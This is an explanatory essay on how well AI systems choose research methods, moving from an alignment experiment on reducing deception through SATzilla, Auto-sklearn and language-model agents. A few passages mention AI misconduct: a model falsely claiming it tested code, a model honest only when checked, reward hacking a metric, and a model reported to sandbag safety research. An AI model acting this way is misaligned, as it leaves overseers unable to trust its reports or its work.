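# Can AI systems choose suitable research methods?

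## What choosing a research method involves, and why it matters for alignment research

Method choice means deciding, before knowing the result, which approach, experiment, measure or analysis to use for a question. Execution is the work that follows, which includes writing the code, running the experiment and reporting the numbers. For decades, computer programs have made narrow method choices, such as picking one algorithm from a short list. Developers now also build research agents, which are language models with tools (a code editor, a command line, computing clusters) that plan and run research steps over many turns. These agents make method choices all the time, even when nobody has asked them to.

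How well AI systems choose research methods matters a good deal for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. AI companies plan to hand much of this research to AI. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that such a system could also serve as an automated alignment researcher. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, calls the use of AI to speed up safety research the laboratories' main alignment strategy. For this plan to work, AI agents must be able to choose sound experiments as well as run them.

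### The decisions inside one experiment

Suppose a company's chat model sometimes claims to have tested code when it has not. A team proposes training the model further on example conversations in which the assistant admits what it left undone, and wants to know whether this training reduces deception.

An AI system choosing a method to test whether an intervention "reduces deception" first has to decide what that phrase means. It could mean fewer false claims about testing code, fewer false claims of every kind, or fewer false claims when the model has no reason to expect a check. The last reading is the hardest to test and probably matters most for safety, because a model that had learned to be honest only when it expects a check would do well on the other two.

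The team then chooses an approach. It could train the model and compare its behaviour before and after. It could look inside the network for a pattern of activity that accompanies false statements, and check whether the pattern fades. Or it could train a known lie into a test model and see whether the remedy removes it. With the third option, the team knows what the model was hiding, but the lie it studies is artificial.

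The researcher next chooses a comparison and a measure. A second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on unrelated conversations makes a fairer comparison than the original model, because almost any extra training can shift a model's behaviour. The choice of measure alone can determine the headline result. Suppose that before training, the model makes a claim about testing in all of 1,000 answers, and 200 of the claims are false. After training, it declines to say in 400 answers and makes a claim in the other 600, and 100 of those claims are false. It would be correct to report either that false claims fell by half, from 20% to 10% of all answers, or that they fell by one sixth, from 20% to 16.7% of the answers that make a claim.

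The team can also go wrong in the analysis. If it trains three copies of the model with each training method and gives every copy 1,000 prompts, it has 3,000 answers per method but has tried each method only three times. Because the question is about the training method, an analysis that treats every answer as a separate trial will make the result look far more certain than it is.

Finally, the team must decide when to stop or switch approaches. After two weeks the difference may be small and noisy, and they could train more copies, look for a better measure, move to another approach or drop the idea. The choice depends on what they expect from each option and the time and resources each would take, and there is no protocol for making it.

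Execution can go wrong at any of these points too. A bug in the script that counts false claims is an execution error that a careful programmer can fix, but careful programming can't repair an experiment that makes the wrong comparison. The final result depends on both the choice of method and its execution, which makes it hard to grade the choice alone. A good plan with a bug in it and a poor plan that the team ran perfectly can both end in "no effect".

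### Choosing from a menu and inventing the options

Some choices are among a fixed set of options. If the team has five lie detectors and wants to use them on forty models, it can run every detector on every model and use the resulting table of 200 scores to see which detector did best on each model. Researchers can then compare any chooser with the default (the one option with the best average) and the oracle (an imaginary chooser that always takes the best option), and report how much of the gap between the two it closed.

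Most research decisions have no such table. The team above chose among three approaches only because somebody had thought of those three. A fourth might have been better, and nobody can compute an oracle over an endless list of possible approaches. Having to invent the options also adds a way to fail. An agent may rank its own ideas correctly even when all of them are poor, and it would then get a perfect score on a test that measures only the ranking.

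The boundary between choosing from a fixed list and choosing freely is blurry. A program that combines parts from a fixed list can have millions of possible methods without inventing any parts, and an agent free to propose any method may still use the same few standard techniques every time. To interpret a result, readers need to know whether the system had to come up with the options itself and whether anyone ran the options it didn't choose.

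### Accounts of research taste

Researchers use "research taste" to mean good judgment about which questions, experiments and conclusions are worth pursuing, but they disagree on how much the term covers.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave the best-known early account of how to choose research problems in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. He pressed scientists to name the important problems in their field and explain why they were working on something else. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he excluded time travel, however great the reward for solving it.

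Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses the term mainly for the ability to choose good problems. Olah treats it as a skill that people can practise, though a slow one to learn because it may take months to find out whether an idea was good. One exercise Olah suggests is to list research ideas and ask a mentor to rate them.

Neel Nanda, who works in the same field at Google DeepMind, defines taste most broadly, as what guides every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to investigate and which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. Nanda traces it to intuition, knowledge of the field, a sense of the larger picture, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. Nanda expects people to learn to make the small decisions first, because feedback on an experiment's design can arrive within hours or days,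 while feedback on the choice of a problem can take years.

In the deception example, Olah's account is mostly about the question, Hamming's is about the question and the approach, and Nanda's covers all five decisions. Two tests of "research taste" can therefore measure different abilities. If Nanda's point about feedback also applies to AI systems, which learn from feedback too, they should become good at designing single experiments well before they become good at choosing problems. This is a conjecture, but it is useful to compare it with the cases.

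### Tasks that a measurement can settle, and tasks that it cannot

A task is outcome-gradable if people can judge success by an agreed measurement, without expert opinion. Alignment research has a fair number of these tasks, which frmsaul calls "number-go-up" tasks. Examples include resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and auditing games, in which an investigator looks for a flaw that someone else has hidden in a model. Anyone can check the score, so a laboratory can give such tasks even to an AI it does not trust.

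Developers collect tasks of this kind into benchmarks, standard sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule, to compare systems. A benchmark works only if its problems are sound and its answers are new to the system. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI dropped a popular programming benchmark because of flawed tests and because benchmark material had leaked into the data that developers train models on. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. Five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

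Evaluators usually guard against leaks and lucky picks with a held-out test, which consists of data or tasks that they keep from the chooser and use only to score its final choice. In the deception example, an agent might tune the training method on 500 prompts, and the team would then score the result on another 500 that the agent never had. Held-out tests give less protection against reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the measurement's purpose. An agent told to minimise false claims per 1,000 answers could train the model to decline every question about testing. The model would get a perfect score even on the held-out prompts, but users would learn nothing about their code.

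Other parts of alignment research have no score. frmsaul gives the example of determining whether a safety technique will keep working in smarter models. Forecasting the risks of future systems is similar, because the systems do not exist yet, and once they do, the answer may come too late to be useful. frmsaul leaves it to human researchers to decide which metrics are worth improving, describe how systems might cause harm, and interpret surprising results. A bad choice of method can go unnoticed on such tasks. An agent may also do poor work without it being apparent. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks.

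Fast progress on gradable tasks is therefore weak evidence of progress on the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's results on benchmarks with well-specified tasks have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as they used to (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports the figure, cautions that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

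### What laboratories delegate today

The laboratories delegate much of the work of carrying out research to AI systems, along with a growing number of small choices, but little of the decision about what to study. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

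OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents from January to August 2026 into six phases of AI research and development defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Output rose in every category, notably in code, technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This comparison somewhat understates planning, because OpenAI measured the volume of text and a decision takes fewer words than a program. Still, it fits the company's own description of who sets priorities.

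In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The first two rows compare March with October, and the last two cover 1 August to 18 October.

| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
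| Research tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may partly reflect better delegation rather than better agents. Deciding which jobs to give an agent is itself a choice of method, and when a researcher does it well, the agent's success rate goes up. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed by OpenAI, their employer, faulted the agents' research judgment. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas.

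Anthropic's figures suggest that agents there already make many of the middle-sized decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of research automation that rates work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and did none of the measured work with full autonomy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). On this scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it under a person's supervision from a broad prompt, which fixes the question but leaves much of the approach open. But the ratings come from Claude itself, which studied how people did about 15,000 sampled tasks before a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

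More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's comparison of the next step its best model proposed in a research session with the one the human researcher chose. The model's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings on the news site gentic.news. These comparisons were made in projects that someone had already chosen and begun. According to the same summary, humans are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end, which are the first and last decisions in the deception example.

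### Four ways to score a choice

Researchers need a standard to judge whether an AI chose well, and the studies use four. If an agent had designed the deception experiment, evaluators could run its design and measure the outcome, ask alignment researchers whether they would have picked it, or compare it with the experiment that a published team later ran. They could also insert a mistake, such as the wrong comparison, into a finished design and see whether the agent finds it.

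| Standard | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | The chosen method worked on this task | Whether judgment, execution or luck produced the result |
| Agreement with experts | The choice matches informed opinion, even on work nobody has run | Whether the experts are right |
| Likeness to what researchers later did | The AI anticipated a choice that people really made | Whether a different choice would have been as good or better |
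| Detection of a planted flaw | The AI notices an error that the evaluators know is there | Whether it would notice natural errors, or design a sound study itself |

Only the first standard judges a method by its actual results, and it requires a task whose outcome can be graded. The other three can be applied to the harder parts of alignment research, but they are limited by the knowledge and judgment of whoever supplied the answer. If the experts share a blind spot about deception, an agent with the same blind spot will score well.

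## Choosing a solver from a fixed set: SATzilla

Algorithm selection means choosing one algorithm from a list to solve a given problem. It is one of the simplest forms of method choice, and computer scientists have studied it for fifty years. The usual formulation comes from a 1976 paper by John Rice and has five parts: a space of problems, a set of features that describe each problem, a set of algorithms, a measure of performance, and a mapping that takes a problem's features and returns an algorithm. If f(i) stands for the features of problem i, and c(a, i) for the measured performance of algorithm a on that problem, where lower is better, the designer looks for the mapping s that minimises the sum of c(s(f(i)), i) over all problems.

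The mapping uses only a problem's features, so two problems with identical features get the same algorithm even if they need different ones. The choice of features therefore limits how well a selector can perform. Rice called this choice "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the algorithm selection problem (quoted in Szeider, 2026, *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings*).

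### How SATzilla works

The best-known selector, SATzilla, works on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers translate many practical tasks into this form, including scheduling and verifying hardware and software, and then solve them with programs called SAT solvers.

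No single solver is best on every formula. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) ran seven solvers on formulas from earlier competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run. Among the formulas that at least one of the seven could solve, March_dl04 solved 85% of the randomly generated ones but only 42% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% of the random ones and 84% of the industrial ones.

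SATzilla's developers do most of the work in advance. They collect training formulas, run every candidate solver on each one and record the times. They also compute features of each formula. The 2007 version used 48, including the number of variables and clauses, statistics on how the two are connected, and the results of very short trial runs by simple solvers. Given a new formula, that version then went through these steps:

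1. Run one or two fixed "presolvers" for a few seconds, to dispose of easy formulas. March_dl04 solved almost half of the random and handmade formulas within five seconds.
2. Compute the features, for at most 60 seconds. If this fails, run a backup solver that the developers chose for such cases.
3. Predict how long each solver in the portfolio would take.
4. Run the solver with the shortest predicted time. If it crashes, run the next best.

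In step 3, a separate model for each solver predicts the logarithm of its running time as a weighted sum of features and products of pairs of features. The models use the logarithm because running times range from milliseconds to weeks. Ridge regression sets the weights to fit the recorded times while penalising large weights. Because the predictions are imperfect, removing a solver from the portfolio can improve the results, so the developers also search for the best subset of solvers.

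Later versions stopped predicting running times. *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that compares solvers in pairs. For each pair, a collection of 99 decision trees votes on which solver will do better on the formula, and the solver with the most votes overall runs. With 31 candidate solvers, there can be up to 465 pairs. In training, each formula is weighted by the difference in performance between the two solvers, so a mistake counts very little if one solver takes 10 seconds and the other 11, but a great deal if the other takes 900. Because some formulas' features take a long time to compute, the system first uses the formula's size to predict whether computing the full set would take more than 90 seconds. If so, it skips them and runs the backup solver.

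### Default, oracle and gap closed

To measure how good these choices are, researchers compare a selector with the default and the oracle, which they call the "single best solver" and the "virtual best solver". They pick the default by its average performance on the training problems, and they assume that the oracle spends no time deciding. The gap closed is then:

gap closed = (default cost − selector cost) / (default cost − oracle cost)

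A score of 100% means the selector matched the oracle, and 0% means it matched the default. A negative score means the selector performed worse than always running the default.

In an invented example, the default takes 100 seconds per problem on average, the oracle takes 40, and the selector's chosen solvers take 55. The selector saves 45 of the possible 60 seconds, so it closes 75% of the gap. But if computing the features takes another 9 seconds per problem, the total time is 64 seconds and the gap closed falls to 60%. If computing the features took 45 seconds, the same selector would only match the default.

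Computing the features can take a long time. Xu, Hutter and colleagues report in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* that SATzilla's 2011 version took an average of 31 seconds to compute them for random formulas and 159 seconds for formulas from applications. They counted this time against SATzilla's limit of 5,000 seconds per formula.

### SATzilla's results

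SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, and three golds and two other medals in 2009. In 2011, its developers entered it in a separate analysis track instead of the main contest, to avoid discouraging people from writing new solvers. The organisers later banned portfolio systems for several years for a similar reason, then gave them their own track.

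The table uses the 2011 analysis to compare SATzilla directly with the default and the oracle. It shows the percentage of formulas each solved, and the last column applies the gap formula to these percentages.

| Category | Default | SATzilla 2009 | SATzilla 2011 | Oracle | Gap closed by SATzilla 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 71.7% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 84.3% | 29% |
| Crafted | 49.7% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 68% |
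| Random | 60.3% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 94% |

The 2009 design did slightly worse than the default on application formulas, although it had the same solvers, features and training data as the 2011 design. The 2011 design did better because it chose solvers by weighted votes instead of predicted running times. Selection could also help least in this category, because most of the solvers share a similar design and tend to succeed and fail on the same formulas.

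The following year SATzilla came first in three of the four tracks it entered, according to the SAT Challenge's *Results* (2012). It solved 531 of 600 application formulas, against 475 for the best single solver entered, and 476 of 600 hard combinatorial ones, against 367. It also won the track for sequential portfolios. On random formulas it lost to a single solver, CCASat, which solved 423 to SATzilla's 321.

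### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known mathematical result seems to suggest that choosing a solver this way should not work. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A "problem" here assigns a score to every candidate solution, and the average weights every possible assignment equally. Under that assumption, the scores an algorithm has already found give no information about the remaining scores, so no search strategy can beat random guessing on average.

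Wolpert had earlier proved a similar result for learning from examples, which applies to selectors such as SATzilla. SATzilla learns from old formulas which solvers suit which features. If every possible pattern linking features to solvers were equally likely, what it learned would not help with new formulas, and it would do no better than choosing at random.

The theorem is correct, but real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Almost all possible patterns are noise, with no description much shorter than the pattern itself. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the problems people care about share much structure. They cite *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), in which Lattimore and Hutter show that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is enough for learning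 when the patterns in the data are simple.

The theorem does imply that a selector needs some assumption about which problems it will be given. SATzilla's developers make this assumption explicit in their first step, which is to choose training formulas they believe are representative. If the new formulas are of a different kind, the selector is no longer guaranteed to beat the default.

### The 2015 and 2017 competitions

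*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports the results of two competitions that tested selectors on many kinds of problem. Both used ASlib, a public library of "scenarios". Each scenario records how every algorithm performed on every problem in a set, together with the problems' features. The main measure was average running time, with each failure to finish counted as ten times the time limit.

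The 2015 competition had 13 scenarios. The winner, a newer version of SATzilla called zilla, closed 63% of the gap on a combination of three measures, and every entrant closed more than half. The 2017 competition had 11 scenarios, eight of them new, and its winner, ASAP.v2, closed 62%. Lindauer and colleagues concluded that the field had made little progress in two years, though they considered the 2017 scenarios harder.

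Some results were much worse than these averages suggest. In 2017 the two lowest-ranked systems scored −110% and −151%, so they lost more than a perfect selector would have gained. On one scenario, which measured the quality of solutions to constraint problems, the median score was −59%. Success in one field also did not reliably predict success in another. In 2015 zilla's average rank among eight entrants was 1.4 on the SAT scenarios but 6.5 on the others.

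In some scenarios, even a perfect selector would have gained little over the default. In one 2017 scenario, selectors had to choose the best machine learning algorithm for each dataset, a task known as meta-learning. The oracle was only about 2% better than the default, and six of the eight entrants closed no more than 5% of that gap.

The oracle can also be misleading. In a 2015 scenario of random SAT formulas, the oracle appeared 12 times faster than the default, but most entrants did no better than the default. Many of the solvers make random decisions, and the scenario's data came from a single run of each solver on each formula. The oracle could therefore pick whichever solver had been lucky on that run, and no selector could have predicted this. Lindauer and colleagues planned to withdraw the scenario.

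Luck affected the 2017 ranking as well. ASAP.v2, the overall winner, closed almost 98% of the gap on the scenario where the median entrant did so badly. Lindauer and colleagues reran it on that scenario with 1,500 different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random decisions), and fewer than one in 200 runs did as well. With its median score from those runs, ASAP.v2 would have come third overall. The organisers averaged over ten ways of dividing the data into training and test sets in 2015, but used only one in 2017.

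Poor execution can hide how well a system chooses. In 2017, SATzilla's successor, \*Zilla, closed only 7% of the gap because of a serious bug. Its developers submitted a corrected version after the deadline but before the organisers released the results, and that version closed 43%.

### Language models as selectors

Some recent systems use language models for parts of this process, including to replace the features that experts used to design. Szeider's ZeroFolio treats the problem file as ordinary text. It shuffles the lines, keeps the first 10,000 characters and passes them to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then finds the ten most similar training problems and picks the solver with the best average performance on them, giving closer problems more weight.

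Szeider tested ZeroFolio on 11 ASlib scenarios, where it closed between 18% and 89% of the gap. In nine of the 11, it beat a random forest (a standard learning method that combines many decision trees) that used expert features. The random forest did worse than the default in two scenarios, scoring −21% and −22%, where ZeroFolio closed 55% and 33% of the gap. But on a large mixed set of SAT formulas, the random forest closed 75% and ZeroFolio 68%, so the features that experts had developed for SAT were still useful. Like SATzilla, ZeroFolio needs recorded running times for every solver on the training problems.

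In *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026), a language-model agent reads a description of a family of problems, written in the modelling language MiniZinc, and writes a program to compute suitable features. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) describes AS-LLM, which instead uses a language model to turn each algorithm's source code or description into numbers that a selector can compare with the problem.

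A language model can also choose an algorithm without a record of past performance. In *Agentic Optimization*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) gave five models plain-language descriptions of engineering problems, such as designing a car body to be light and safe in a side impact. The models chose from four evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by repeatedly altering and combining a population of candidates. They also chose settings such as the population size, and could divide a fixed number of trial designs among several runs, reading the results of each before planning the next.

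GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5 beat all four algorithms on the study's two combined measures of solution quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly beat only three of the four, so an engineer who knew the best fixed algorithm would have had no clear reason to use either model. Mashak and Schrum had in mind an engineer with a new problem, who usually does not know which algorithm is best.

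Picking the right algorithm seems to have been only part of the models' success. On the car problem, Qwen chose the strongest of the four algorithms in all ten of its attempts, ran it once each time, and did better than the same algorithm with the study's standard settings. The other four models did worse than the algorithm with standard settings. Claude and Gemini spread their budgets over 20 or more runs and used half of them on a weaker algorithm. On a mechanical actuator design problem, the four algorithms performed about equally well. GPT split its attempts evenly between two of them and beat all four, so its advantage must have come from the settings.

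This also means that the usual upper limit, an oracle that picks among four algorithms with fixed settings, does not apply, because the models could change the settings. To isolate the choice of algorithm, an evaluator would have to tune the four algorithms as well. The sample was also small, with ten attempts per model on each of these problems. On a fifth task, designing molecules to block a coronavirus protein, several models refused some of the work as biologically sensitive.

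*BBOWP-Bench* (2026) leaves even more decisions to the model. It presents optimisation tasks as word problems, and the model has to work out which quantities to vary, what range to vary them over, and which search algorithm to use.

### What SATzilla did not have to decide

SATzilla's developers chose the solvers it could select from. For the 2007 version, they studied the results of earlier competitions by hand and picked seven. The program could drop solvers from the list but not add any. It lost on random formulas in 2012 because CCASat was not among its 31 solvers, and no choice from those 31 could have matched it.

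Experts also designed the features, the part of the work that language models have done most to replace. People chose the performance measure too, and that choice can change which selector looks best. Two scenarios in the 2017 competition used the same constraint problems, algorithms and features, but one scored running time and the other solution quality. On running time, a system called Sunny-fkvar closed 95% of the gap and ASAP.v2 closed 59%. On solution quality, Sunny-fkvar closed 11% and ASAP.v2, with its lucky seed, closed 98%.

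Choosing a measure for SAT is fairly easy, because a user wants a correct answer quickly, and speed and correctness are both simple to check. The team in the deception example has no agreed measure and no table of past results to learn from.

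## Choosing a machine learning pipeline: Auto-sklearn

Automated machine learning (AutoML) extends algorithm selection from a short list of programs to an enormous number of combinations of steps and settings. The task is usually to predict one column of a table from the others, for example whether a patient will return to hospital, given their age and test results. A practitioner builds a pipeline, a series of steps that clean the data, transform the columns and fit a learning algorithm. Most steps have hyperparameters, settings chosen before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest.

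*Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer, Klein and colleagues, 2015) introduced Auto-sklearn, one of the best-known AutoML systems. The paper defines AutoML as producing predictions for a new dataset without human input and within a fixed computing budget. Auto-sklearn can choose among 15 classification algorithms, 14 ways of transforming the columns and four ways of preparing the data, which together have 110 hyperparameters.

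The system has to choose the algorithm and its settings together, because the ranking of algorithms depends on how well someone has tuned them. A support vector machine may do worse than a random forest with its standard settings and better after tuning. Researchers call this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH. To state it, divide the training data into K parts. For each part i, let Vᵢ be that part, which the system keeps for validation (comparing the options), and let Tᵢ be the rest, on which it trains. The problem is then:

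choose A and λ to minimise (1/K) × Σᵢ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here A is an algorithm, λ is a setting of its hyperparameters, and L is the loss (a measure of error) on Vᵢ after training on Tᵢ. The sum runs over all K parts, so the system searches for the combination of A and λ with the lowest average validation loss. This is called K-fold cross-validation. An alternative, holdout, needs less computation because it uses a single split.

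### How the 2015 system works

As with SATzilla, the developers did much of the work in advance. They took 140 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and spent 24 hours per dataset searching for a good pipeline. They also computed 38 meta-features of each dataset, such as the number of rows, the number of classes and how skewed the columns are. These play the same role as SATzilla's features. Learning from past datasets in this way is a form of meta-learning.

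Given a new dataset, Auto-sklearn does the following:

1. Compute the same 38 meta-features.
2. Find the 25 stored datasets whose meta-features are closest, and try the pipeline that worked best on each.
3. Continue with Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the loss of untried pipelines from the results so far, and the system picks a promising one, balancing unexplored regions against regions that already look good. It then runs the pipeline, updates the model and repeats.
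4. Combine the models from the search into an ensemble, which averages their predictions. The system starts with an empty ensemble and adds whichever model most improves the validation score, 50 times over. It can add the same model more than once, which gives that model more weight.

To see what meta-learning and ensembles contributed, Feurer and colleagues ran Auto-sklearn with both, with each alone, and with neither, for an hour each on the 140 datasets. They left the dataset under test out of the stored results. Meta-learning helped from the first pipeline it suggested and helped most at the start. Given more time, the version without meta-learning caught up on some datasets. Ensembles improved the results with and without meta-learning.

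A more detailed comparison on 13 datasets confirmed that no single algorithm was best on all of them. A kernel support vector machine had the lowest error of the 15 algorithms on a dataset of handwritten digits (1.5%), but on the pc4 dataset its error was 21.4%, compared with 12.5% for the best algorithm, AdaBoost. Auto-sklearn's error was close to the lowest on both datasets (1.6% and 12.9%), although it had 48 hours to search and each single algorithm had 24.

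Auto-sklearn, like SATzilla, was limited by the list of algorithms it could choose from. Without meta-learning or ensembles, it did significantly better than an older system, Auto-WEKA, on six of 21 datasets and worse on three. On those three, the algorithm that Auto-WEKA chose in more than half of its runs was not on Auto-sklearn's list.

### Why Auto-sklearn 2.0 uses a fixed portfolio

The second version no longer looks for similar datasets, and *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons. Computing the meta-features took time, and the system failed in one track of an AutoML competition because this step ran too long. Many meta-features are not defined for categorical columns or missing values, and it was unclear which ones mattered for which problem. The 25 suggested pipelines could also be nearly identical.

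The replacement is a portfolio of 32 pipelines that is the same for every dataset. To build it, the developers ran a large set of candidate pipelines on 208 datasets. They first picked the candidate with the lowest average error, then repeatedly added the one that most improved the portfolio. Later additions therefore tend to do well on datasets where the earlier ones do badly. On a new dataset, the system tries these pipelines in order and goes on to Bayesian optimisation if time remains.

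The table compares three ways to start the search by their average error (lower is better) on 39 datasets that the developers had not used to build the portfolio. The errors are scaled so that easy and hard datasets are comparable.

| Start of the search | After 10 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 5.98 | 3.84 |
| Pipelines from similar datasets | 5.29 | 3.98 |
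| Fixed portfolio | 3.70 | 3.08 |

These figures are for holdout validation. The portfolio also had the lowest average error under all seven other validation strategies tested, at both time limits. More than half of its advantages over the similar-dataset method were statistically significant.

This suggests that the first system was not very good at predicting which pipelines would suit a dataset. If similar meta-features had reliably indicated suitable pipelines, suggestions tailored to the dataset should have beaten a list that ignores it. After an hour, the tailored suggestions did slightly worse than Bayesian optimisation alone under holdout validation, and only slightly better under the other seven strategies. The comparison with the portfolio is imperfect, because the portfolio had seven more pipelines and its developers had removed the redundancy. But much of the benefit of meta-learning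 evidently came from having good pipelines to try early, and both versions find out what suits a dataset mainly by testing pipelines on it. SATzilla can't rely on this approach to the same extent, because once a solver has finished a formula, there is no longer any need to choose one.

Auto-sklearn 2.0 still makes one choice by recognition. It picks one of eight strategies for validating pipelines and dividing time between them, using only the number of rows and columns in the dataset. Like SATzilla's later design, it chooses by a vote over pairs of options. After ten minutes, the selector's error was 3.58, against 3.69 for the default strategy and 2.33 for the oracle, so it closed about 8% of the gap between them. After an hour, it did slightly worse than the default (2.47 against 2.44). Choosing a strategy at random gave errors of 8.32 after ten minutes and 6.18 after an hour, so finding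 a good default reduced error far more than adapting the strategy to the dataset did.

A simple safety rule also mattered more than the selector. If a dataset is larger than any in the training collection, the system switches to the strategy that needs the least computation. Without that rule, the selector's error after an hour rose from 2.47 to 5.43, mostly because of a few huge datasets.

### Benchmarks and tabular foundation models

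Feurer and colleagues also compared AutoML systems on the 39 datasets of the 2019 AutoML Benchmark, giving each run an hour on eight processor cores. Auto-sklearn 2.0 was best on 19 datasets and had the best average rank, 1.79, followed by H2O AutoML with 2.38 and the original Auto-sklearn with 2.64. A tuned random forest, which involves no choice of algorithm, beat Auto-sklearn 2.0 on three datasets. *AMLB* (Gijsbers, 2022) describes a later version of the benchmark that covers nine systems and 104 tasks, and the ranking of the systems differs between groups of tasks.

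The main current benchmark is TabArena, which uses 51 datasets. It rates methods on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees, came first when each algorithm used its single best setting, but three others overtook it when each algorithm could combine several settings. A simulated ensemble of all the algorithms did better than any single algorithm and better than AutoGluon, a leading AutoML system. AutoGluon itself relies heavily on combining models. It trains many kinds and feeds the predictions of some into others. The strongest systems therefore avoid part of the choice by using several options at once.

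Tabular foundation models reduce the choice further. A developer trains one large neural network in advance, often on artificial tables. Given a new table, the network reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels, with no separate training or tuning. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that such models led on small datasets, but the leading one, TabPFN v2, could handle only 10,000 training rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the model's developer, puts the current limit at a million rows. The new model leads AutoGluon 1.6 by 130 Elo points on TabArena, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons, and takes a fifth of the time.

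AutoML systems have also added these networks to the models they choose from. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), AutoGluon 1.5 included TabPFN v2 in its ensemble. In figures from *TabFM-Auto* (2026), AutoGluon's TabArena score rose steadily from 1,506 points for version 1.3 to 1,661 for version 1.5, although the margins of error are around 100 points or more.

For many ordinary tables, then, a user can skip the choice of algorithm and settings with little or no loss of accuracy. But on BeyondArena, a more varied benchmark, Prior Labs reports that tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on large tables. They also do better when the model must predict for a later period or for a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives on new groups and later periods.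 A user still has to know whether the data come in groups or change over time, and test the model accordingly.

### Language-model agents compared with AutoML

In principle, a language-model agent can use methods outside any fixed set. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) argues that AutoML systems are more rigid than agents, which can implement any algorithm, and that AutoML systems often fail to beat simple methods when data are scarce. Direct comparisons so far suggest that agents are better at supplying options than at searching through them.

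*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for improving the training of a small language model. Each method had 24 hours on a graphics processor and three attempts. Some could only adjust 14 hyperparameters, while one kind of agent could rewrite the training code. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. All methods started from a score of about 0.991.

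| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (classical optimiser with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE (classical optimiser) | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | The code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES (classical optimiser) | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5-27B agent | The code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B agent | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

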